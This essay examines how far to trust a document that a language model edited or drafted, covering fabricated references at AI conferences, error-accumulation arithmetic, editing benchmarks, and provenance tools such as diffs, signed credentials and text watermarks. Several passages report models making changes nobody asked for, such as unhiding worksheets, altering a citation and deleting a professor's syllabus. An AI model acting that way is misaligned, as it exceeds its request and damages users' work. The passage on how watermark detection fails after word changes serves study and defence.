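# How far to trust the rest of a document after an unreliable AI has worked on it

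## What it means to trust a whole document, and three answers to one kind of error

Many research papers, company reports, legal briefs and computer programs are now written partly by people and partly by language models, computer systems that write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Language models make mistakes that tend to read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them. A reader who finds such a mistake, or who only knows that a language model worked on the document, has to decide how much of the rest to believe. Checking everything would settle the matter, but for a long document that can take as much work as writing it again.

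The problem is older than language models. A *generator* is any process known to err that wrote or altered part of a document, such as a language model, a careless assistant or a faulty transcription program. A *mixed document* contains some content from people and some from a generator.

In 2026 scientists argued publicly about one kind of mistake in mixed documents, the *fabricated reference*, which is a citation to a work that does not exist. Researchers more often call it a "hallucinated" reference. Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them, some of which got past expert reviewers. Three institutions then had to decide what a fabricated reference means for the rest of the paper, and each gave a different answer.

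### What NeurIPS, ACL and arXiv decided

According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in AI research, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each reviewed by three to five experts. GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, then ran more than 4,000 of the accepted papers through a program that searches the web and academic databases for every cited work. After a staff member confirmed each flagged reference by hand, the company reported fabricated references in at least 53 papers.

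In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports the NeurIPS board's reply that even if 1.1% of the papers had fabricated references, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". The board suggested that an author may have given a language model a partial description of a work and asked it to format an entry for the reference list. The author would then have had a real paper in mind, and the error would have come from formatting the reference rather than from the experiments or proofs. The board is right that a fabricated reference does not by itself show that a finding is wrong. But it did not say how often this innocent explanation is true, and it admitted that working out the implications would take significantly more effort.

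Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, thought the board had focused on the wrong thing. In a sarcastically titled post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, she grants that honest accidents happen. A friend of hers, hurrying to meet a deadline, gave a language model a complete and correct list of references and asked for minor formatting fixes. The model added a paper that does not exist, listing the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers. But she argues that even an accidentally invented reference is invented evidence, because authors cite earlier work to support what they say, and that a conference should treat it as it would treat invented experimental results. On this view it does not matter how much of the paper is sound or how likely its main conclusions are to be correct. She adds that authors who don't check the model's output either do not know what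 errors language models make, which is hard to believe of machine learning researchers, or do not prioritize getting the facts right.

The comparison with experimental results is only partly convincing. An invented measurement usually supports a paper's conclusion directly, while an invented reference may support a sentence that nobody disputes. One commenter on the post gave the example of health research, where authors routinely cite a burden-of-disease study to explain why diseases are bad. Hullman's main point still holds, though, because it concerns what a conference should tolerate. If the organisers suggest that a paper may still be sound despite an invented reference, authors will keep taking chances with unchecked output. She even thinks it matters little whether NeurIPS allows corrections to the 2025 papers or requires retractions, so long as it tolerates no invented references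 from then on.

NeurIPS has since moved some way towards her position. Under the NeurIPS Main Track Handbook (2026), authors are responsible for the entire content of a paper, including its references, and fabricated references violate the Code of Conduct. The organisers could adopt that rule without retracting the board's statement, because they can hold authors accountable for a false reference and still think their theorem is correct.

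The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, took a stricter position. During the final checks on papers already accepted for its 2026 meeting, an automated system flagged doubtful references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the works did not exist. The chairs then rejected over 100 papers. They wrote in the *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* that a citation formally asserts a relationship between two works, and that fabricating this relationship compromises "the integrity of the entire document". They also worried that invented references would spread from paper to paper until they were accepted as knowledge. It did not matter to them whether a person or a language model had invented the references.

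The chairs withdrew the conference's endorsement of the papers but did not declare the results false. They acknowledged that reviewers had found the papers worthy of acceptance, and they named no fault in anyone's experiments. ACL later announced that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so a paper with the same findings and a corrected reference list can presumably be resubmitted. Although the phrase about the entire document could literally mean that the findings are no longer credible, the chairs' actions suggest a narrower meaning.

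arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, acted against the authors themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalties on the social network X on 14 May 2026. Dietterich (2026) started from arXiv's Code of Conduct, under which everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however those contents came about. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, he went on, "this means we can't trust anything in the paper". Fabricated references count as such evidence. So do leftover remarks from the model to its user, for instance a note that the data in a table are illustrative and that the real numbers still have to go in.

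The penalty is a one-year ban, after which the author may post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review condition applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

Dietterich's inference is about the authors' conduct. The invented reference shows that nobody checked the reference list, which suggests that nobody checked the model's other output, and a reader of an unreviewed paper has little to go on besides the authors' own checking. So "can't trust" may mean only that the reader has lost the usual reason for believing the contents and needs another, such as a successful repetition of the experiment. It need not mean that the contents are probably false. The step from the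 reference list to everything else is weak, since people who neglect a bibliography may still take care over their data. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for his work on research integrity, accepts that step. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), he asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they skip so easy a check. How much one error shows about the rest depends on what produced it, and neither Dietterich nor Sanders gives a figure.

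### Truth, reliability and punishment

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what each institution was deciding. There are three separate questions: whether a particular claim is true, whether the document is reliable enough for a given use, and whether anyone should punish the author or deter others from doing the same.

The NeurIPS board was talking about whether a paper's findings are true, which a false entry in the reference list doesn't settle. The ACL chairs had to decide whether the papers were fit to publish in proceedings that later researchers will build on. Dietterich defended a punishment, a ban on future submissions, with a claim about reliability, which is why his position sounds so much more sweeping than the other two. Hullman can ignore the probability that the conclusions are correct because the argument is mostly about deterrence, but a reader who has to use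 the paper tomorrow needs to consider it.

The answers can differ. Another commenter on Hullman's post recalled publishing an influential paper with a major error in its second sentence, apparently introduced by a copy editor whose changes the authors had not read carefully. The sentence was wrong, but the authors deserved little blame and the paper remained useful. A mathematician might also invent half her bibliography to look well read and still give a valid proof. She would deserve a penalty, but anyone able to follow the proof could rely on it.

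arXiv's treatment of very large teams also shows that its penalty follows blame. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, arXiv will not suspend the whole author list and will look to the collaboration to find and sanction the person responsible. The paper is no more reliable for having had three thousand signatories. Nor does the absence of a ban say much in a paper's favour, for arXiv has no equivalent sanction for discredited theories or poor evidence, as ScienceAlert pointed out in criticising the policy.

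Most of the debate over the ban has been about its severity and its effects. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that a fabricated reference is like driving three miles an hour over the limit and deserves a speeding ticket. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), because she thinks it mainly targets paper mills, businesses that produce research papers for sale. In the same article, Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of offending manuscripts a year and hear the appeals. He argued that if they punish only a few, authors have little reason to stop. All three may be right, but a reader of one of the affected papers would still not know whether to believe it.

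Whether a document is reliable enough also depends on what the reader wants to use it for. Suppose a paper describes a new method for sorting medical images, and five of its forty references do not exist. A student who wants a guide to earlier research should not use it. An engineer who can run the method on images with known diagnoses risks little by trying it, because the test will show whether the method works. A hospital that plans to adopt the method based on the paper alone takes a much greater risk than the engineer. These readers differ in what they can check independently and in how much harm a mistake would do.

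### From single claims to the whole document

A *claim* is the smallest part of a document that can be checked as right or wrong. It can be a sentence, a reference, a figure or a line of code. The *error rate* is the share of a document's claims that are wrong. If a report contains 200 claims and 4 are wrong, its error rate is 2%.

Two people may report different error rates for the same document because they count different things as errors. Goldman reports that some of the references GPTZero flagged began as real papers, but the model had expanded an author's initials into a guessed first name, dropped a co-author or paraphrased the title. Hullman calls a reference hallucinated when the average reader cannot, in a reasonable time, identify the cited work well enough to track it down. A wrong first name is still an error, but it would usually not meet that definition. The choice of definition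 can change the count a great deal. In a review of the computing education literature, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary slips, and that 30 contained fabricated information.

Trust in single claims does not add up to trust in the whole. Take a report with 200 claims, each 99% likely to be right, and suppose that they are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the first two are both right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Each further claim multiplies the result by 0.99 again, and for all 200 the chance is

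0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13%. A reader with excellent grounds for believing any sentence in the report has excellent grounds for thinking that something in it is wrong. For an even chance that the whole report is free of error, each claim would have to be about 99.65% likely to be right. For a 95% chance the figure is 99.97%, roughly one error in 3,900 claims.

This is less alarming than it looks, because the expected number of errors in the same report is two, and the chance that at least 195 of the 200 claims are right is about 98%. Few uses of a document require every claim to be right, rather than nearly every claim. The 98% figure assumes that the claims are independent. If they were instead all right or all wrong together, there would be a 99% chance that every claim was right and a 1% chance that every claim was wrong.

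Philosophers call this the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but both attitudes seem reasonable, probably because a small doubt about each of many statements adds up to near certainty that at least one is false.

In real documents some claims matter more than others, though the calculation so far has treated them all equally. Suppose the conclusion of the 200-claim report rests on only eight of its claims, and the rest provide background, illustration and acknowledgement of earlier work. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is about 92%. The report is then very likely to contain an error, but the claims its conclusion rests on are very likely all correct. The NeurIPS board's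 defence holds only if the fabricated references in the papers in question were similarly unimportant to the conclusions. Sometimes such references are unimportant, but a reference may also be the only support given for a premise, and if that reference is fabricated, the premise is left unsupported.

An error at the other extreme appears in one of the papers that Shah (2026) collected from arXiv and from submissions to ICLR 2027, another AI conference, for *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*. The paper contained tables of results with a notice that all the values were "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced by real ones. Shah notes that such notices do not establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to mislead. But if the notice is accurate, a paper whose argument is its table of results has nothing to support its conclusion, even if its other claims are all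 correct. arXiv's policy puts a leftover note of this sort in the same class as a fabricated reference, which is sensible if the aim is to identify authors who did not check, but the two errors have very different consequences for a reader.

How easily a reader can spot an error is a poor guide to how much it matters. Miller told Grove that fabricated references do little damage to the literature because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real work for something it does not say is much worse. A reader can expose an invented work in a minute by searching for its title, but has to read a real one to find out that it has been misreported.

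## What errors to expect before checking

A reader can roughly estimate how many errors a mixed document contains before checking it. The estimate helps the reader decide how much to check and how to interpret any error they find. A single wrong figure should worry a reader who expected no errors more than one who expected ten.

The number of errors to expect depends mostly on what the AI did. If it only changed the formatting, it had few chances to make a claim false. If it restructured the document, it had a chance to change every claim. If it drafted new text or supplied references, it added claims that perhaps nobody has checked. The length of the document and the number of rounds of editing also matter. The best evidence is about editing, because researchers can compare the document before and after.

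### Repeated restructuring

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks that Microsoft Research released in April 2026. The tasks cover 52 professional domains, with documents such as accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and Python programs. The starting documents are real ones from the web, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (about 1,500 to 3,750 words of English text).

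Measuring editing errors normally requires preparing a correct answer for every task. The researchers avoided this by using only edits that a second edit can undo. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it is given the files and told to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each round trip counts as two interactions, and the researchers ran ten round trips in a row, with different edits, so that errors could accumulate. They also gave the model several related documents that were irrelevant to the task, as might happen in an office.

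A separate program for each domain then breaks the original and the returned document into parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it substantially.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip | Share of all loss due to such drops |
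|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

On average, the three best models lost 25% of the content, and the full set of 19 lost half. Python was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved the programs almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98% or higher in only 11 of the 52 domains.

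Most rounds did almost no harm and a few did a lot, although the averages suggest a steady loss of a few points per round. Gemini's drops added up to an average of 22.2 points per run, of which 19.2 came from drops of at least 10 points. (The total is slightly more than the final loss because scores sometimes recovered.) Only 38% of its runs had such a large drop, so those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points each to large drops, while small drops accounted for about 3 points per run. Hardly any document therefore lost close to the average of 19%. A large drop need not mean many errors, though, because one wrong value in a heavily weighted part can lower the score a lot.

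Longer documents fared worse in a separate test on five domains, where GPT 5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens, 79.0% at 4,000 and 59.9% at 10,000. The score is a proportion, so length would make no difference if the model made errors at a constant rate per claim. A reader of a long document should therefore expect a higher error rate as well as more errors. If the score is the share of content that survived, a document ten times as long had nearly five times the share damaged, and so nearly fifty times as much damaged content. After a single round trip the gap was much smaller, 97.3% against 90.1%.

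The damage is harder to predict from the number of rounds. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 94.2% of the content after the first round trip, and ten equally bad ones would leave 0.942¹⁰, or about 55%. It actually kept 73%, probably in part because most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so some were repeated, and repeated edits do less damage. When GPT 5.4 repeated one pair of edits ten times, it kept 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied. The damage continued after 20 interactions. By 100, GPT 5.4 had fallen below 60%, though it was losing content more slowly by then.

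The type of edit also made some difference. In about 15,000 single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that required splitting and merging or sorting items into categories scored lower than tasks that changed short pieces of text in place. The correlations between edit type and score were all below 0.1, so the type of edit is a very weak guide to the errors in any one document. Scores fell more clearly as the number of operations in a task rose, from an average of 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for tasks with five. The model also did somewhat better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, such as reports and briefs.

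Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the content lost by the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest of the Claude models' loss was content that was still there but wrong. A reader may notice that a list has shrunk from thirty items to twenty, but a list that still has thirty items looks intact even if the amounts in it have changed. A better model makes fewer errors, but a reader will miss a larger share of them at a quick look.

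### How far the DELEGATE-52 results carry over

The similarity score measures how much of a document survives, not how well the model did what the user asked. A bad edit that is easy to undo gets a high score. Laban and colleagues had a language model classify some 12,400 editing steps, and it judged that the model under test had attempted only part of the instruction in about one in six. Undoing half an edit is easier than undoing all of it, so the scores may make the models look better than they are. The score also cannot show whether an error came from the edit or from its reversal. The test excludes much of what people ask for, such as tightening the prose, because no unique second edit would restore the original.

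Other features of the test make the results look worse than ordinary use. Nobody looked at the document between rounds, whereas a person who reads each version may catch a missing section before the next edit builds on it. Four models also took the test with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and their scores fell by a further 6 points on average, but this setup was basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial products add checking steps and tools made for particular kinds of file. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying it, and the note gives no figures for such products.

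The models are also out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer ones, which seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. Scores had been rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. For a current model used in the same way, a 25% loss is probably too pessimistic. The broader patterns are a safer guide than the percentages. In both strong and weak models, varied edits led to worse results and a few rounds caused most of the damage. Longer documents also fared worse, but the researchers tested the effect of length on only one model.

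### Small edits, formatting and changes nobody asked for

When a user asks for one small change, the main worry is what else the AI changed. Newer benchmarks test this directly, and some include later models.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or inserting a chart and labelling it. Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model passed 87.1%, more than the 82.8% average of three people who did the same tasks. The other systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Opus 5 returned 59 usable documents that contained errors. Most had a wrong setting or a faulty internal structure. In four the model had changed the wrong thing, and in one it had made a change nobody requested. These five errors occurred in less than 1% of the tasks.

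This is encouraging, but the test documents contained little beyond what each task required, so there was not much to damage, and the checks covered only selected properties of the surrounding material. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, used office files that already held formulas, notes and approvals, and found more unrequested changes. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made every requested change correctly on the 50 easiest of the 170 tasks in their benchmark, OfficeEditBench. In eight of those 50 tasks, it also made a hidden worksheet visible.

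None of the three systems tested met all the requirements on any of the 50 hardest tasks, which involve a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a text document at once. Codex delivered complete sets of files for 49 of them, and all 49 failed the check that text outside the requested edit had stayed the same. That check may be too strict, since every output failed it. Wu and Wu warn that their checks can reject legitimate alternatives, and nobody has independently reviewed the verdicts. The individual cases are more informative than the totals. One system replaced a formula for an average with its current value, so the figure was right but would no longer update. Another edit correctly changed a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice, an error that a reader who checked only the new deadline would have missed.

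*DocOps* (2026) uses the term "destructive editing" for cases where an agent completes a local change by damaging formulas, styles or headings elsewhere. Even a request that sounds like pure formatting can be unsafe if the AI can delete files. Tom's Hardware reported an extreme case in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where a year of lecture notes also disappeared. A single story doesn't show how often this happens.

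In programs, the unrequested changes can be much larger than the requested one. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two tiny bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. Because the researchers had made the bugs, they knew the smallest possible repair, which in half the cases was a single token. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix one bug that needed a change to only one line. On average, the successful repairs changed about 20% more of the function than necessary. That excess fell to 13% when the researchers told the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

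These extra changes are not necessarily mistakes, since the repaired programs passed their tests and some of the larger repairs were legitimate alternatives. But tests cover only some of what a program does, and the generator may have made a mistake in any line it rewrote. If the person who used the generator did not ask it to leave the rest alone, the reader should assume that it changed more than the request required.

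### Drafted text and fabricated references

Errors are harder to predict in newly drafted text than in edits, because there is no original to compare it with and the editing benchmarks do not cover it. A reader who has checked earlier work by the same model on the same subject can base an estimate on those results. Researchers have counted errors on a very large scale for one type of claim, references.

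Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise the two largest studies in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. In one of them, Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*) examined about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which about 97.1 million had an identifying number that the researchers could look up. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

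The figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 papers comes from the other study, in which Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references from four archives. They searched for titles that match nothing in the main scholarly databases and counted only the increase from the years before language models came into use. By this method, 0.39% of the references in 2025 papers on arXiv do not exist, compared with 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% on PubMed Central (biomedicine), and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law).

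Both studies cover PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Biomedical papers have about 50 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means one fabricated reference for every seven or eight papers. Topaz and colleagues found one affected paper in 458 for the same year. If each affected paper has one or two fabricated references, the first estimate is about forty times the second. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. A search that starts from identifying numbers cannot catch an invented work that has none, so the *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum. A search by title catches those works, but may also count real works that the databases lack.

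Counts are higher at computing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from leading language technology conferences and their workshops and confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 295. The share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.70% at EMNLP, the last conference of that year. These are also minimum figures. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar share, 2.3%, for 2026 papers at a computing education conference.

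All these rates are averages over papers whose authors used a language model for the references and those whose authors didn't. A reader who knows that a language model supplied the references should expect a much higher rate. If, for example, language models supplied one in ten of arXiv's 2025 references and people invented none, the rate among the generated ones would be 3.9%, ten times the published average. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the published rates suit a reader who doesn't know how the authors made the reference list.

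### Do errors come in groups?

*Clustering* is the tendency of errors to occur together in the same passage, task or type of claim. It affects the starting estimate because the same average number of errors per document can come from many documents with a few errors each or from a few documents with many. It also makes a small sample of claims less informative.

Fabricated references cluster in certain papers. Topaz and colleagues checked 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. If the references had been scattered at random, about 4,043 papers would have been affected. Sakai and colleagues' data also suggest clustering, although they stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabricated reference. Their program first flagged suspicious entries, most of which turned out to be harmless. Among papers with one flagged entry, 5.45% had a fabricated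 reference. If each flagged entry had that chance independently of the others, about 20% of papers with four flagged entries would have at least one fabricated reference, but 61% did.

Fabricated references probably cluster in certain papers because some authors took references from a generator and most did not. A paper with one fabricated reference is much more likely than others to contain a second, but this doesn't show that a given generator's errors cluster among the references it produces. The clusters are also often small. In Sakai and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged entries.

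In DELEGATE-52, a few round trips caused most of the loss, which is good evidence that editing damage is concentrated in particular tasks. Errors can also repeat by type. All eight easy spreadsheets that Codex got wrong in OfficeEditBench failed because a worksheet that should have stayed hidden did not. It is less clear whether errors are concentrated in particular passages or topics, because the DELEGATE-52 score covers the whole document and does not show where the damage is.

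These studies also don't settle whether papers with fabricated references have more errors of other kinds, because the people who counted the references did not check the papers' tables, proofs or data. Dietterich and Sanders infer from a neglected bibliography that other parts of the paper were handled carelessly too. But as Sakai and colleagues point out, authors can pick up a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager, in which case it is little evidence of how they handled their data. A reader who finds a fabricated reference can reasonably raise their estimate of errors a good deal for the other references, and by less for the rest of the paper.

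### A worked estimate

Suppose a report of about 3,000 words contains 200 claims, and a model like GPT 5.4 restructures it four times with nobody checking in between. On DELEGATE-52, that model had lost 10.7% after four interactions. If we treat the loss as the share of claims that are now wrong, which is only roughly right, we should expect about 21 errors.

By that point, though, only 23.5% of the model's runs had suffered a large drop. Small drops cost it about 6 points over all 20 interactions, so 2 points over the first four is a fair guess for the other 76.5%. The runs with a large drop must then have lost

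(10.7 − 0.765 × 2) / 0.235 ≈ 39 points.

The reader should therefore expect about a three in four chance of roughly 4 wrong claims and a one in four chance of roughly 78. Hardly any report would have close to 21.

The chance of serious damage and the number of small errors should both be lower with a newer model or a person reading each version, though the published results do not show by how much. Both would be higher for a longer report. If the generator also added ten references, those need a separate estimate, because the editing results do not cover them. At the 3.9% rate from the arXiv illustration, the chance that at least one of the ten does not exist is 1 − 0.961¹⁰, or about 33%.

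## Finding out which parts the generator changed

The estimate of 4 or 78 wrong claims applied to the whole report because its reader did not know which of the 200 claims the generator had changed. A reader who can identify the changed claims knows where to start checking, and may be able to rule out the generator as a source of error in much of the document.

A document's *provenance record* is the evidence of who or what produced or changed each part of it, and when. A reader can use it to sort passages into those the generator left untouched, those it wrote or altered, and those of unknown origin. Every passage starts as unknown. It counts as untouched only if it matches a version from before anyone used the generator, and as written or altered once there is good evidence that the generator worked on it. Missing evidence doesn't change a passage's status, so an unknown passage stays unknown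 even if a detector finds no sign of AI in it or the author doesn't mention using AI.

Some kinds of evidence are far stronger than others, so it saves work to start with the strongest and use the rest only on passages where it's still unclear whether the generator changed anything.

### Comparing the document with an earlier version

The best evidence is a copy saved before the generator was first used. A comparison program, such as the Compare command in Microsoft Word or a programmer's "diff" tool, finds the text that two versions share and marks everything else as added or deleted. It compares the wording directly instead of judging style or estimating probabilities, so it is almost never wrong about whether two passages match. Any error in wording that both versions share was there before the generator was used. Comparison also reveals deletions, which nobody can see from the finished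 document alone. It would immediately show the condition lost from the OfficeEditBench contract, that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

People can draw the wrong conclusions from a comparison with the old copy. The old copy may already contain generated text, for example if a colleague drafted a section with a chatbot before anyone saved a clean version. After a restructuring, the program may report a moved paragraph as one deletion and one insertion, so the reader should search the old copy for a sentence before calling it new. An unchanged sentence can also take on a different meaning when the text around it changes. "Sales fell by 4% that year" may match the old version exactly but now be false because the model changed the year in the previous sentence. And a comparison of the visible text misses hidden changes, such as a spreadsheet formula that the model has replaced with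 its current value.

Three versions of a document are more useful than two. The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which takes papers that argue for a view, allowed authors to use AI on the text only for copy-editing and similar small changes. For 123 doubtful submissions, the track's chairs asked for a version history with three marked points: the paper before AI, the paper just after the AI's heaviest edits, and the paper as submitted. Authors had to show that the AI had added no new substance between the first two points, and that their own later edits amounted to proper verification. Comparing versions can settle whether the AI added substance, but it is weaker evidence of verification, because an author can check a sentence carefully and leave it unchanged, or polish it without checking anything.

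### Edit histories and prompt logs

If nobody saved a copy from before the generator's first use, the software may have. Google Docs and the cloud version of Word keep earlier versions labelled with times and account names, and a reader with access can often recover the one they need.

The version history is a less reliable guide to who wrote what. It identifies the account that made a change, so text pasted from a chatbot appears under the name of whoever pasted it. Six hundred words that appear in one second were not typed, but they may have come from the author's own notes. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves a history that looks like ordinary writing. Histories also tend to disappear when people export a document or email a copy.

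A prompt log records what people asked a model to do and what it returned. It is most useful for finding text the model drafted, because the reader can search the document for sentences from the model's answers. The request alone is a poor guide to what changed. Zhu and colleagues' models rewrote far more of each program than the repair needed, and a court declaration filed for Anthropic describes a model that altered a citation when asked to format it. A log can be incomplete, since the author may have used a second tool or a private account. Nobody seems to have measured error rates for histories or logs. Software projects keep stricter, signed records of how a program was built.

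### Signed metadata

Some programs attach digitally signed statements about a file's origin to the files they make or edit. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the attached record is called a Content Credential. According to the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, anyone can verify who signed the statements and that neither the statements nor the file have changed since. The signature does not make the statements true, and the specification offers them only as "trust signals" for a person to weigh.

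Credentials suit images better than reports. Claude, Anthropic's model, attaches one to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the credential, so a file without one may still come from Claude. A credential shows that Claude processed the file, but not which parts Claude changed or whether Claude was the original author.

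A plain text file has no separate place for metadata, so C2PA writes the metadata in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally select a particular form of the character before them. Each selector can stand for one of the 256 possible values of a byte, so a string of them within a paragraph can hold a whole signed record. The record is meant to survive copying and pasting.

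In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for these characters. They add that Unicode has already deprecated or abandoned several attempts to put such information into invisible characters, but grant that C2PA's version is unlikely to disturb searching or display. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, C2PA's own specification recommends it only where no other is feasible, and there are separate methods for source code and web pages.

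Even if the invisible characters survive, the method works poorly on documents that mix human and AI text. The signed record contains a digital fingerprint of the text, and any later edit breaks the match. This helps detect tampering with a finished press release. But if colleagues revise a report after the model drafts it, the match will fail unless someone signs the new version, and the failure won't show which parts the model wrote.

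### The author's own account

Asking the author takes little effort and can reveal a lot, since only the author may know that a model drafted the third section and nothing else. An admission is usually credible because authors seldom have a reason to invent one, but a denial deserves less weight. Authors in the NeurIPS position paper track had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rules. The chairs still rejected 22 submissions in which a detector classed at least half the text as AI-generated, but whose authors had declared no AI use or omitted the declaration. The chairs concluded that declarations were not enough, given how many papers seemed to break the rule.

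The 22 cases don't give an error rate for declarations, because the count combines false denials with missing answers and relies on a detector, which can be wrong, to flag suspicious papers.

An honest author can also be mistaken. Hullman's friend asked a model for minor formatting fixes and got an extra reference as well. Before he noticed it, he would have said in good faith that the model had changed nothing of substance. It therefore helps to ask which tool the author used, on which passages, what the author asked it to do, and whether anyone read the result. The answers show where the generator was used, but they are much weaker evidence that it left the other passages alone.

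### Watermarks and detectors of AI text

A reader who has only the finished text must rely on statistical evidence. Some AI companies now put a hidden pattern, or watermark, into the wording. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model often has several next words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

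A watermark test proves very little on a short passage, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key marks one of two equally good words as preferred at each choice, and watermarked text uses the preferred word three times out of four. A person who doesn't know the key will use it about half the time. Over 100 choices, the chance that a person uses the preferred word at least 75 times is less than one in a million. Over eight choices, the chance of using it at least six times is 37/256, or about 14%.

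The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic says the same is true of much computer code and of proofreading, where only the handful of corrections carry the watermark. Names, figures and references most need checking, but they carry the least watermark. If a model changes one figure while correcting the grammar of a page, the watermark will almost certainly not reveal it. The watermark also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, or detect text from another company's model.

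Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) when it is set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. If someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

Suppose a 6,000-word report consists of 40 such passages, of which the model wrote four. If nobody edits the model's wording, the detector should flag 3.2 of the four and 0.36 of the other 36, so about 90% of its flags would be right. Only about 2% of the passages it did not flag would be generated. If people changed a quarter of the words in the model's passages, the detector would flag 0.68 of the four, and about a third of its flags would be wrong. Of the unflagged passages, 8.5% would be generated, compared with 10% of the whole report, so the lack of a flag on edited text is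 almost no evidence that a person wrote it.

Most readers cannot run these tests yet. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

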